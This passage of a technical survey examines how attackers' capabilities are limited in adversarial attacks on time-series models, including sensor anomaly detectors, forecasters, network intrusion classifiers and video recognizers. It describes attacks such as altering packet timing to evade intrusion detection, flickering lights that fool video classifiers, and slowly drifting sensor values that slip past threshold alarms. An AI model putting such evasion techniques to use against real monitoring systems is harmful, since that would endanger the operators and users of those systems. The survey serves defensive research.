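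where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $B$ holds each sensor's average reading. If the mask is 1 at a frame, that frame stays unchanged. If it is 0, the average replaces every reading in the frame, and a value in between mixes the two. The detector learns to keep its score low on both the clean and the altered sequences. Hojjati and Armanfard report that this improved detection on a standard benchmark and made performance decline more slowly as noise increased.

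The mask network is supposed to find a small number of sensitive frames. It minimizes

$$-A(\tilde{X}) + \lambda\|M\|_1$$

where $A$ is the detector's anomaly score. The first term rewards a higher score, and the second is meant to keep the altered region small. But as written, the second term has the opposite effect. With 100 frames, leaving everything unchanged gives $\|M\|_1 = 100$, while replacing every frame gives 0. The penalty therefore favours replacing more frames. To match the stated aim, it would have to apply to $1 - M$, the share of each frame that the average replaces.

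Even with this correction, the penalty would not limit the number of altered frames. Replacing 5 frames completely gives $\|1 - M\|_1 = 5$, but so does moving all 100 frames 5% of the way towards the average. The $L_1$ norm sums how much each frame is replaced, so it equals the number of altered frames only if every mask entry is exactly 0 or 1. Turning the penalty into a fixed cap would not fix this.

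Hojjati and Armanfard also prove a bound on how much additional noise can change the detector's score. If noise changes each reading by at most $\epsilon$ before masking, the score changes by at most $L\epsilon\|M\|_1$, where $L$ measures the detector's sensitivity and includes a factor for the number of sensors. A smaller $\|M\|_1$ lowers the bound because the mask then replaces more of the input, including its noise. In use, however, the detector reads the full sequence without a mask, which is equivalent to setting every entry of $M$ to 1. The bound is then $L\epsilon T$, and sparsity no longer reduces it.

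A strict frame limit would need another step during training. After the second network produces a mask $M$, the program could keep the mask's values at the $k$ frames where $1 - M$ is largest and set the mask to 1 everywhere else. The detector would then train against changes to at most $k$ frames.

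## Limiting how many values change in each frame

The value limit $m$ restricts how many values an attacker can change in each frame, whereas a frame limit restricts when they can act. The value limit often represents the number of sensors the attacker controls. If someone has tampered with two of a machine's 17 sensors, $m$ is 2. An accelerometer that measures movement along three axes supplies three values per frame, so modelling an attacker who controls it requires $m = 3$.

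For video, the value limit can represent the area of the image that the attacker covers. A sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a greyscale image gives $m = 100$. But the limit also permits changes to 100 scattered pixels, which a sticker cannot make, so it overstates what this attacker can do. For a message such as a network packet, the value limit is the number of fields the sender can set. A list of those fields describes the attacker better than their number, because the limit permits changes to any fields and the sender can change only the ones on the list.

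### Two compromised sensors out of six

Suppose six thermometers measure the same tank, and an attacker can change the readings of two of them in each frame. An attacker who must keep the same two throughout has 15 possible pairs to choose from. If the attacker may choose a new pair in each frame, there are $15^{10}$, or about 580 billion, possible sequences of pairs over ten frames.

The difference also affects which defences work. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees in three successive frames and the attacker adds 3 degrees to each reading they alter. With a fixed pair, two thermometers average 23 over the three frames and the other four average 20, so the defender can spot the two that differ. With a free choice, the attacker can alter thermometers 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. All six then average 21, so comparing their averages doesn't reveal the attack. Taking the median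 of the six readings in each frame gives 20 in both cases, but this defence needs several sensors that measure the same thing.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) assumes that the attacker alters the same set of sensors at every time step. It argues that a changing set of constant size is unrealistic because the attacker would have to give up some sensors at each step to gain others. This is convincing if the limit reflects how many sensors the attacker has broken into, but less so if the attacker can reach every sensor and alters only a few at a time to avoid notice. A defence that works when the set can change also works when it is fixed, so allowing the set to change is the more cautious assumption.

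### Attacking a forecast through other series

An attacker may be unable to touch the series they want to influence. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, give the example of someone who wants to distort the forecast for one stock and does so by trading in others. Their attack changes the history of some series to mislead the forecast of a target series, under three conditions:

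$$\delta^{\mathcal{I}} = 0, \qquad s(\delta) \le \kappa, \qquad \max_{t,i}|\delta_{t,i}| \le \eta$$

The first condition forbids any change to the target series $\mathcal{I}$. In the second, $s(\delta)$ counts the series that the attacker changes at any point in the history, and $\kappa$ limits this count. The third caps the size of each change at $\eta$. Apart from the protected target, this is a three-limit set with $k = T$, $m = \kappa$ and $\epsilon = \eta$, in which the attacker must choose from the same $\kappa$ series in every frame.

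The deterministic version of the attack first ignores $\kappa$ and uses projected gradient descent to change all the series, clipping each change to $\eta$. It then adds up the absolute changes in each series. It keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals, excluding the target, and restores the rest.

This procedure can miss effective attacks because the gradient search also changes the target series, and the changes it finds in other series may depend on those that the last step removes. Liu and colleagues describe the last step as finding the nearest permitted perturbation in $L_2$ distance, which would require ranking the series by the sum of their squared changes. That ranking can select different series from a ranking by absolute total. For example, a series with changes of 3, 0 and 0 has a smaller absolute total than one with three changes of 1.2 (3 against 3.6)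 but a larger sum of squares (9 against 4.32). However, the nearest perturbation is not necessarily the most harmful.

The stochastic version learns a probability of altering each series and a normal distribution for drawing the changes. Gradient descent can adjust both together, so the method avoids the abrupt selection at the end. However, it keeps only the average number of altered series within $\kappa$. With ten series, one target, $\kappa = 3$ and equal weights, each of the other nine has a 30% chance of being altered, and more than three of them change in about 27% of draws. Liu and colleagues note that a lower average makes violations rarer. An average of 0.3 guarantees that at most three series change in at least 90% of draws.

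It is also unclear whether the stochastic version keeps to the size cap. A normal distribution has no upper limit, and the published steps include no clipping, although the result is supposed to stay within $\eta$. If the code did not clip the changes either, the comparison between the two versions would favour the stochastic one.

### How far the forecasts moved

Liu and colleagues attacked DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecasts ten series together and gives a range of likely values for each. The data were hourly traffic in San Francisco car lanes, hourly electricity use by individual customers, half-hourly taxi rides in New York and daily views of Wikipedia pages. Each history had 96 steps, or 120 for Wikipedia. The researchers tried separately to halve and to double the original forecast, and reported the larger of the two errors.

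The error measure is the weighted quantile loss, which compares several points in the forecast range with the true value. Lower is better. For the deterministic attack on a model with no defence, it was:

| Dataset | No attack | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 5$ | $\kappa = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.277 | 0.464 |
| Electricity | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.577 | 0.828 |
| Taxi | 1.214 | 1.315 | 2.032 | 2.561 |
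| Wikipedia | 0.165 | 0.243 | 0.426 | 0.628 |

The attacker never changed the history of the series being forecast. Altering one other series raised the electricity error by 20%, and altering five doubled it. The error bars are wide, with an error of 0.285 ± 0.168 without an attack and 0.341 ± 0.211 with one altered series, so the effect of altering one series is much less certain than that of altering five or nine.

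On the traffic data, altering one or three series slightly lowered the forecast error. This can happen because the attack aims for half or double the original forecast, and a small shift toward either target can bring an inaccurate forecast closer to the true value.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the stochastic attack is generally stronger. It was stronger on the electricity data, where altering five series more than tripled the error, and on the Wikipedia data. But the deterministic attack was stronger on the taxi data for $\kappa \geq 3$ and on the traffic data for $\kappa \geq 5$.

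In all these tests, Liu and colleagues set a generous size cap $\eta$ of half the largest absolute reading in the history. If a traffic lane's occupancy peaks at 0.6 during the day, the attacker could raise a night-time reading from 0.05 to 0.35. The results are good evidence that errors spread from one series to another, but they do little to show that an attack could cause this unnoticed.

The links between series also matter more than the damage to the altered series. In one test, Liu and colleagues altered the fifth electricity series and measured the error on the first. An attack built for a model that forecasts each series separately raised that error from 0.288 to 0.322. An attack built for the joint model raised it to 0.390, three times the increase.

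### Defending the forecaster

Liu and colleagues tried three defences. Data augmentation adds random noise to the training data. Randomized smoothing also averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. A mini-max defence trains the forecaster against the stochastic attack while the attack adapts to the forecaster. The defender does not know the attacker's $\kappa$ or target, so the training attack used $\kappa = 5$ and could alter any series.

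These are the errors under the deterministic attack with $\kappa = 9$, which lets the attacker alter every series except the targets:

| Dataset | No defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Taxi | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.542 | 2.237 |
| Wikipedia | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

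The mini-max defence worked very well on two datasets and modestly on the other two. Its small advantage on the electricity data depends on the error measure, because the defended model had a higher average percentage error than the undefended one (125% against 101%). When the stochastic attack altered one electricity series, the model had a higher quantile loss with any of the three defences than with none.

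Without an attack, the mini-max defence raised the error on the clean Wikipedia data from 0.165 to 0.233, while the two noise-based defences roughly halved it. A developer who expects an attacker to control only one or two series might therefore prefer one of these simpler defences for this dataset.

Randomized smoothing comes with a certificate. For $d$ series and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the forecast falls below any given set of values changes by at most

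$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

With ten series and $\sigma = 0.1$, moving one series by 0.01 in all 96 frames gives a bound of about 3.1 on the change in probability. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the certificate gives no guarantee for this small perturbation. The experiments also scaled the noise to each reading, whereas the proof assumes noise of the same size everywhere.

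### Fields that a sender can change

Intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, has a natural limit on how many values can change in each frame. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (Hartl, Bachl and colleagues, 2020) trains a recurrent network that reads a connection packet by packet and, after each packet, classifies the traffic as malicious or not. Each packet is a frame with 15 values, including its length, the time since the previous packet, its direction, the port numbers and several protocol flags.

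Hartl and colleagues let the attacker alter only the length and timing of packets, because changing most of the other fields could break the connection. Both values could only increase, because a shorter packet would carry less information and a shorter wait between packets might be physically impossible. The attacker could alter only the packets they sent, except in botnet and backdoor traffic, where they control both ends of the connection. The perturbation model therefore has a fixed set of two values with one-sided size limits, and the direction of each packet determines which frames the attacker can alter.

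Even so, a Carlini-Wagner attack disguised about 80% of the malicious samples as harmless traffic, using changes that Hartl and colleagues considered acceptable. Neither of the two fields had seemed important for classification. In a test of how much accuracy depends on each field, removing the timing had no measurable effect and removing the length lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A field can give an attacker a way to change the output even if it adds little information that the other fields lack.

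The simplest defence is for the network to ignore the fields that the attacker can alter, which are packet length and timing. On CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of over two million connections, this reduced accuracy per connection from 99.7% to 99.3%, which more than doubles the errors, adding about 8,000 for every two million connections. Accuracy per packet fell further, from 99.1% to 98% when the network ignored the two fields only in packets from the attacker's side, and to 96.7% when it ignored them in both directions. Hartl and colleagues infer that length and timing matter most in the first few packets, so ignoring them mainly reduces the accuracy of early detection.

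They report that leaving out the fields gave complete resistance to adversarial examples, except that botnets could still succeed when the network ignored the fields in only one direction. The resistance follows from the threat model, since the network no longer reads anything that the attacker may change. It depends on the list of alterable fields being complete. For example, a program that opens a connection can usually choose its own source port, which the network still reads.

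Hartl and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which keeps all 15 fields. After a few rounds, the attack could no longer produce a significant number of adversarial examples for most types of malicious traffic, and accuracy was essentially unchanged after 50 rounds. This looks like a better trade-off than leaving out fields, but they tested the defence with the same attack they had used in training, whereas leaving out the fields protects against any method of choosing their values.

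### Pooling the changes over the whole input

Some attacks keep the total number of altered values low without limiting how many change in any single frame. *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) studies black-box attacks on classifiers of spoken Arabic, brain signals, human activities and driving. Its starting point is ZOO, which estimates the gradient for one value at a time by raising and lowering that value slightly and comparing the outputs. For 17 sensors and 30 frames, one full gradient would take 1,020 queries. The tests allowed 2,000 queries, so choosing the right values to probe was important.

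Three changes to ZOO together raised the average success rate from 50% to 76% and reduced the number of altered values by 64%. The first starts with a larger probing step, because a very small one often has no effect on the output, and reduces the step whenever the estimated gradient is zero. The second starts from a successful attack and repeatedly restores the least-changed value to its original, readjusting the others to keep the attack working. The third concentrates on values that seem to have the most influence.

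Chen, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting*, introduced nVITA, the n-values attack, which fixes the number of changes in advance. As Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, describe it, nVITA represents a perturbation as $n$ triples:

$$(t_1, f_1, p_1), \ldots, (t_n, f_n, p_n)$$

One attack describes each change as a triple of time step, feature (such as one sensor) and size. It searches for perturbations using differential evolution, which combines and mutates a population of candidates and keeps the best. The attack needs only the model's forecasts, but may take thousands of iterations.

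With $n = 1$, the attacker alters one value in one frame, as in the three-limit set with $k = m = 1$. A larger $n$, like the count that Shen and colleagues use, is as ambiguous as a cap on $L_0$, since five changes could affect one sensor in five frames or five sensors in one frame. A success rate for a pooled budget therefore gives little information about how many sensors an attacker must control, unless the paper also reports which values the attack altered.

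Xiao and colleagues trained a small network on perturbations from nVITA to predict which points to alter and by how much. They report similar damage with far fewer queries to the target, which suggests that the vulnerable points follow a pattern. The attacker must first run nVITA to collect the training examples, so the method reduces the total number of queries only when there are many inputs to attack.

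### When the true state can still be recovered

Control engineers who study compromised sensors often limit the number of sensors an attacker controls but let those sensors report any value. They aim to recover the true state of a physical system, such as its position and speed, from readings that include false ones.

Fawzi and colleagues consider a system with state $x^{(t)}$ and sensor readings $y^{(t)}$:

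$$x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = Cx^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and $C$ describes what each sensor measures. The attacker's errors $e^{(t)}$ can be of any size but affect only a fixed, unknown set of at most $q$ sensors. The defender can recover the starting state from $T$ frames if and only if, for every nonzero $z$,

$$\left|\{\, i : (CA^t z)_i \ne 0 \text{ for some } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T-1 \,\}\right| > 2q$$

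Here $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, and the left side counts the sensors $i$ whose readings would differ between the two states in at least one frame. Any two starting states must therefore produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors.

Consider a cart that moves at a constant speed. It has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and an attacker controls one of the three:

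| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position sensor A | 10 | 11 |
| Position sensor B | 15 | 16 |
| Speed sensor | 1 | 1 |

The cart may have started at 10, with a false reading from B, or at 15, with a false reading from A. The speed sensor's readings fit both explanations. The two starting states produce different readings on only two sensors, and the defender would need them to differ on more than $2q = 2$ to tell which is correct.

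Replacing the speed sensor with a third position sensor solves the problem. If the new sensor reads 10 and then 11, B must be the compromised sensor. Two frames are necessary because one gives the position but not the speed. Six position sensors could tolerate two compromised ones, since $6 > 4$, but not three, which could all report the same false position and split the sensors evenly.

*A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a simpler rule, under which an estimator works if the attacker controls fewer than half of the measurements.

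The first version of the cart is a counterexample to the 2023 survey's rule, because one compromised sensor out of three is too many. Fawzi and colleagues prove that having fewer than half of the sensors compromised is always necessary and, for almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, sufficient. The exceptions are rare among random matrices but may be common in real machines, where engineers design speed sensors not to respond to position.

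The best possible method for finding the true state looks for the state that explains the readings with the fewest compromised sensors, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues make the problem convex by replacing this count with the sum of the lengths of the sensors' error vectors over time. This is the same idea as the $L_{2,1}$ penalty in the video attacks, with sensors in place of frames. However, it can fail where the exact method succeeds. Suppose three sensors measure one quantity whose true value is 0, and the first reports three times that quantity. If the attacker makes the first sensor read 3 while the others read 0, an estimate of 0 gives a total error of 3 and an estimate of 1 gives a total error of 2. The convex method therefore chooses 1, although 0 requires only one false sensor.

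Checking how many compromised sensors a system can tolerate is also hard. The direct method may have to examine every subset of sensors, 64 for six sensors and over a billion for 30. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) describes a similar problem when the attacker can also corrupt actuators, the parts that carry out a controller's commands.

Noise makes sensors harder to compare, because uncompromised sensors no longer agree exactly and a small false reading can pass as noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) shows that a defender with three noisy sensors, any one of which may be compromised, can still identify two that are reliable enough to use.

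### Why the result does not carry over to classifiers

These guarantees depend on knowing $A$ and $C$. The defender can reject a false position because the equations predict where the cart should be. A classifier trained on examples has no such equations to check its inputs against. Engineers could learn a model of the dynamics from data, but its errors would act like extra noise and make attacks harder to detect.

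The condition also describes what the best possible method could recover, and a trained network may do much worse. With six thermometers and one compromised, the median stays within the range of the other five readings. A network that averaged all six would be off by 100 degrees if the compromised one read 600 degrees too high. But a classifier may not need the true state. If the label is the same whether the cart started at 10 or at 15, the classifier can be right even when nobody can tell which sensor is false.

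## Limiting the size of each change

Fawzi and colleagues let compromised sensors report any value. Most attacks on classifiers and forecasters also limit the size of each change to $\epsilon$. A single $\epsilon$ is enough for greyscale video, where every pixel uses the same scale, but not for a machine with different kinds of sensors.

Suppose a tank's thermometer reads about 20 °C and its pressure gauge reads about 100 kilopascals (kPa), with standard deviations of 0.2 °C and 0.05 kPa in steady operation. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker may change a temperature reading by up to 2.5 standard deviations and a pressure reading by up to 10. If an engineer records the pressure in pascals instead (1 kPa is 1,000 Pa), the same $\epsilon$ allows a pressure change of only 0.01 standard deviations.

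*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), which covers network traffic and phishing websites, argues that norms other than $L_0$ have no meaningful interpretation for inputs that mix types of data, so it favors $L_0$, which counts the altered values. That claim is too strong, because dividing each sensor's changes by a suitable scale makes them comparable. The paper also keeps each continuous value between the lowest and highest values seen in its class. This rules out impossible readings, but it would still let a temperature jump across its whole normal range in one frame.

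### Choosing a scale

The simplest remedy is a separate limit for each sensor, such as 0.4 °C for the thermometer and 0.1 kPa for the gauge. Someone then has to choose and justify every limit, and a fixed limit may be wrong if a sensor's noise grows with its reading.

Other rules calculate the limit from the data. The table shows how large a change four rules allow for the tank. The last two columns should describe the same change in pressure, since only the unit differs.

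| Rule | Temperature | Pressure recorded in kPa | Pressure recorded in Pa |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ for every value | 0.5 °C | 0.5 kPa | 0.5 Pa |
| 1% of the current reading | 0.2 °C | 1 kPa | 1,000 Pa |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.4 °C | 0.1 kPa | 100 Pa |
| 2 times the variance | 0.08 °C | 0.005 kPa | 5,000 Pa |

Limiting each change to a percentage of the current reading gives the same pressure limit in either unit, but it forbids any change to a reading of zero. At 0 °C the attacker could not alter the thermometer's reading at all, although the thermometer is as noisy as at 20 °C. The limit also depends on where the scale starts. One percent of 20 °C is 0.2 degrees, but 1% of the same temperature in kelvin (293 K) is 2.9 degrees. Pal and colleagues' percentage limits have the same weakness. Setting a minimum limit for each sensor would fix the problem at zero.

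The standard deviation has the same unit as the readings and does not depend on where the scale starts, but it varies with the recording. If the tank warms steadily from 20 °C to 80 °C, the temperatures have a standard deviation of about 17 degrees. Two standard deviations would then allow changes of about 35 degrees, even though the thermometer's noise is still 0.2 degrees. A sensor that reads the same value throughout has a standard deviation of zero, so the attacker could not change its readings at all. Measuring the noise separately, during steady operation, is safer.

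In their study of forecasting models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues scale the limit by the variance of the input:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{var}(x)$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so its unit is squared too. In the table, changing the unit from kilopascals to pascals raises the permitted change from 5 Pa to 5,000 Pa. The rule makes series with different scales comparable, as intended, only if the data have already been standardized, so that the variance and the standard deviation are both 1. Without standardization, series with large numbers would get much looser limits. Even with standardization, the tested values of $\epsilon$ allow changes of 0.25 to 1 standard deviation per reading, which is not obviously small.

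### Limits based on measured noise

Fink and colleagues started from the noise in CERN's two radiation monitors. Their classifier uses a window of recent frames to determine whether the crystal is steering stray particles as intended ("channeling"), only partly ("partial well"), or not at all.

They model the electronic noise as Gaussian, which has no maximum, so they cap it at a multiple of its standard deviation that covers nearly all of the noise. The right multiple depends on how many readings it has to cover. Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of single readings, but the longest window has 630 frames with two readings each, or 1,260 readings. If the noise is independent between readings, all of them stay within three standard deviations only about 3% of the time, and covering them all 95% of the time takes about 4.1 standard deviations.

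In the main experiments, the shared component described earlier could change a reading by at most 0.10 times that monitor's standard deviation over the window, and the monitor's independent component could change it by at most 0.02 times. A reading could therefore move by at most 0.12 standard deviations. Fink and colleagues chose these limits from normal recordings and consider them a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations.

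Scaling the limit by a window's standard deviation permits larger changes in a window with a tall peak than in a flat one, because the peak raises the standard deviation. This is reasonable for beam fluctuations, which grow with the signal, but less so for electronic noise.

### How normalization changes the limits

Before classifying a window, the system subtracts each monitor's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the start of shorter windows to bring them to 630 frames. Standard attack software would normally alter these preprocessed values. Fink and colleagues prove that some of the altered inputs could never occur.

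After normalization, each monitor's readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, the readings 1, 1, 3, 3 become −1, −1, 1, 1. If an attack raises the last normalized value to 1.1, the mean becomes 0.025. No raw window can produce these values, because normalization makes the mean 0. Any change to a single value, however small, also shifts the mean, so every $L_\infty$ ball around a normalized window contains impossible inputs.

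If the attacker raises the last raw reading from 3 to 3.1 instead, the classifier receives approximately −1.00, −1.00, 0.95 and 1.05. Changing one raw frame has changed all four normalized values, so limiting the attacker to one frame of the raw signal does not limit the changes in the classifier's input to one frame.

To measure how much this matters, Fink and colleagues ran PGD on 296 test windows with two libraries, Foolbox and ART. They then ran each modified window through the real system to check whether the change was permitted and altered the label.

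| What the attack took into account | Library | Robust accuracy reported by the attack | Robust accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Everything | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| All but the effect of changes on normalization | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| All but the ban on altering added zeros | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Normalization and added zeros, but only one plain $L_\infty$ limit | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
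| Only one plain $L_\infty$ limit | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

The crudest attack reduced the classifier's measured robust accuracy to 9.5%, instead of 79.4%, but most of the successful attacks no longer worked when the altered windows went through the real system.

However, the last two checked figures are unexpectedly below the 79.4% in the first row. Fink and colleagues define the check as accepting only changes that respect the shared and independent limits. If it worked that way, the cruder attacks found permitted changes that the purpose-built attack missed, and 79.4% overstates the classifier's robustness. If the check accepted any change within the plain limit, the lower figures may only reflect a larger set of allowed changes. The result also depends on the search, since Foolbox and ART ran PGD with the same settings but produced different figures in the first two rows.

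Fink and colleagues then trained the classifier further on altered windows:

| Shared and independent limits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The largest gain, 18.6 percentage points, came at twice the limits that Fink and colleagues considered plausible for noise. At the plausible limits, the gain was 6.8 points. The improvement on clean data was one more correct window out of 296, so the safer conclusion is that training did no harm there. Both training and testing used PGD, so a different attack might find more failures.

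In a demonstration on one recording, a single perturbation within the same limits changed the label from "channeling" to "partial well" across a run of neighbouring windows. Each altered reading had the same value in every window that contained it, as *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* also requires.

### Disturbances chosen by engineers

Domain experts can also describe what goes wrong with the sensors. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues studied software that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn the satellite. The software reads each wheel's spin rate and friction. They tested the four disturbances described earlier (random noise, drift, scaling and missing data), each with a strength $\epsilon$, such as the slope of the drift or the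 fraction of readings removed. The random noise was Gaussian, uniform or Poisson.

The three limits can express some of these much better than others:

| Disturbance | Limits that contain it | What else they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Every value may change by up to $\epsilon$ | Nothing |
| Gaussian or Poisson noise | The same, with a cutoff for extreme values | Many large changes at once |
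| Missing data | A frame limit, with a size limit that reaches the fill-in value | Other false readings in those frames |
| Scaling | Every value may change by a share of its reading | A different factor for each value |
| Drift | Every value may change, with a size limit that grows over time | Large swings late in the recording |

The entry for missing data assumes that the system fills each gap with some value. If the system instead deletes the frame, the altered series is shorter than the original, so no table $\delta$ with as many rows as the original can describe the change.

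The software summarizes the changes in friction as histograms, which two small neural networks use to identify two types of fault and their urgency. Longuet and colleagues could not include the data processing in a proof, so they disturbed each series ten times, computed the histograms, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each bar. The verification program Marabou then checked every histogram between those bounds.

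Marabou's proofs cover the networks' behaviour on that range of histograms, but not under every permitted disturbance of the original series. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the range can miss possible histograms and include impossible ones. Using 100 disturbed copies instead of ten widened the range by only about 2%, so it seems fairly stable for random noise. But an attacker would look for rare, damaging combinations of changes that even 100 random copies are unlikely to contain.

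The networks tolerated drift and missing data well. For most fault classes, removing up to half of the readings made no radical difference. The networks were far more sensitive to scaling, and a change of more than 2% strongly affected the classification. Many of the resulting errors were only in the urgency assigned to a fault. The networks were quite robust to scaling when judged only on whether they still detected the fault, though they were more likely to miss a fault than to raise a false alarm.

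An $L_\infty$ ball large enough to contain the tolerated drift would also contain the scaling that caused errors. If a proof over that ball failed, the engineers could not tell from the failure which disturbance to worry about.

### Limiting the change between frames

A limit on the rate of change, $\rho$, can separate the two perturbations that had equal norms earlier, a constant offset of 0.1 and one that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1:

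$$|\delta_{t+1,i} - \delta_{t,i}| \le \rho$$

The constant offset does not change from frame to frame and the alternating offset changes by 0.2, so a limit of $\rho = 0.05$ allows only the constant one. A rate limit also describes drift well, because a drift of 0.01 per frame satisfies $\rho = 0.01$ however long it lasts.

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, used penalties for a similar purpose. Their attack adds the same colour to every pixel of a frame and varies that colour over time, so the video appears to flicker. Only three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, define the change to each frame. Every pixel in every frame may change, so the attack has no useful limit on the number of frames or the number of values per frame.

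One penalty measures the strength of the flicker and the other its abruptness:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2$$

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \left(\|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{t+1} - 2\delta_t + \delta_{t-1}\|_2^2\right)$$

Here $\delta_t$ holds the three colour offsets for frame $t$, and the last frame counts as a neighbour of the first. In $D_2$, the first term penalizes any change between frames and the second penalizes sudden changes of direction, such as spikes. If all three offsets stay at 0.1, $D_1$ is 0.01 and $D_2$ is 0. If they alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 over an even number of frames, $D_1$ is still 0.01 but $D_2$ rises to $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$. The attack minimizes a weighted sum of the penalties and a loss that falls as the video gets closer to being misclassified.

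Pony and colleagues illustrated the trade-off between strength and abruptness on a video of juggling, chosen because it was hard to attack. Minimizing only the strength gave an average offset of 2.97% of the pixel range and an average change between frames of 4.84%. Minimizing only the abruptness raised the average offset to 7.45% and lowered the average change between frames to 2.20%. They judged the smoother flicker less noticeable, although it was more than twice as strong. One video is weak evidence, but it suggests that a size limit alone is a poor guide to what people notice.

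A flicker computed separately for each video fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of about 1%. A single flicker for all videos needed to be much stronger. The following table shows how often it fooled I3D under different $L_\infty$ limits. "Shuffled" means the offsets were randomly rearranged across frames and colours.

| $L_\infty$ limit (share of pixel range) | Optimized flicker | Shuffled flicker |
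|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 22.9% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 29.3% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 42.0% |

Shuffling the offsets changes only their order, so the frame, value and size limits and all four norms stay the same. It still cut the success rate by more than half, so the attack depended heavily on that order. At the highest limit, even the shuffled flicker fooled I3D on 42% of videos, which means that much of the attack's success at that limit required no careful design.

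Pony and colleagues also reproduced the attack in a room with a colour-changing light bulb. The bulb takes time to change colour, which limits how fast the pattern can change, so they made the pattern smoother. They also trained a version that works from any starting frame, because the bulb and the camera were not synchronized. In simulation, this version fooled I3D on 83.1% of videos. People in the room could see the flicker when the pattern was designed to work on any scene.

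Under a strict rate limit, the largest possible change would depend on how many consecutive frames the attacker can alter and where they are. With $\rho = 0.02$, an attacker who alters one frame in the middle of a recording can move a value by only 0.02, because the frames on both sides are clean. Altering three consecutive frames there allows changes of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02. If they are the last three frames, the changes can be 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, because the perturbation does not have to return to zero.

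### Limits based on what a detector would catch

Some researchers argue that the size limit should be the largest change to a reading that doesn't set off the system's alarm, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden can't exceed it. This argument doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only one quick success and doesn't mind being noticed afterwards.

Many detectors predict each reading and raise an alarm if the residual, which is the actual reading minus the prediction, exceeds a threshold in either direction. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses the term "saturation" for the largest attack signal that doesn't push the residual past the threshold. If the prediction is 20 °C, the clean reading is 20.3 °C and the threshold is 1 °C, the attacker can add up to 0.7 °C or subtract up to 1.3 °C. The size limit therefore changes from frame to frame and differs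 by direction.

The limit also depends on how many false alarms the operators will accept. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) sets its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on validation data. At that setting, about 5% of normal checks would raise an alarm, or 180 an hour for a system that checks once a second. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let the attacker make larger changes without being detected.

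Many small changes can pass a detector that tests each reading separately. Suppose the tank stays at 20 °C and the detector predicts that each reading will equal the previous one. The detector then limits how much the reading can change between frames, but not the total change. If the attacker adds 0.9 degrees in the first frame, 1.8 in the second and so on, every residual is 0.9, below the threshold of 1. After ten frames, the reading is wrong by 9 degrees and no alarm has sounded.

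*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) calls such a test stateless and contrasts it with stateful tests, which track past residuals. It also calculates residuals from a reference trajectory instead of from an estimate of the system's state. If false readings do not affect the reference, the attack above would trigger an alarm in the second frame.

A common stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In one version, the running total is

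$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b)$$

where $r_t$ is the residual and $b$ is an allowance for normal noise. An alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $b = 0.5$ and $\tau = 2$, each residual of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the total. The total reaches 2.4 in the sixth frame and sets off the alarm, when the thermometer is wrong by 5.4 degrees.

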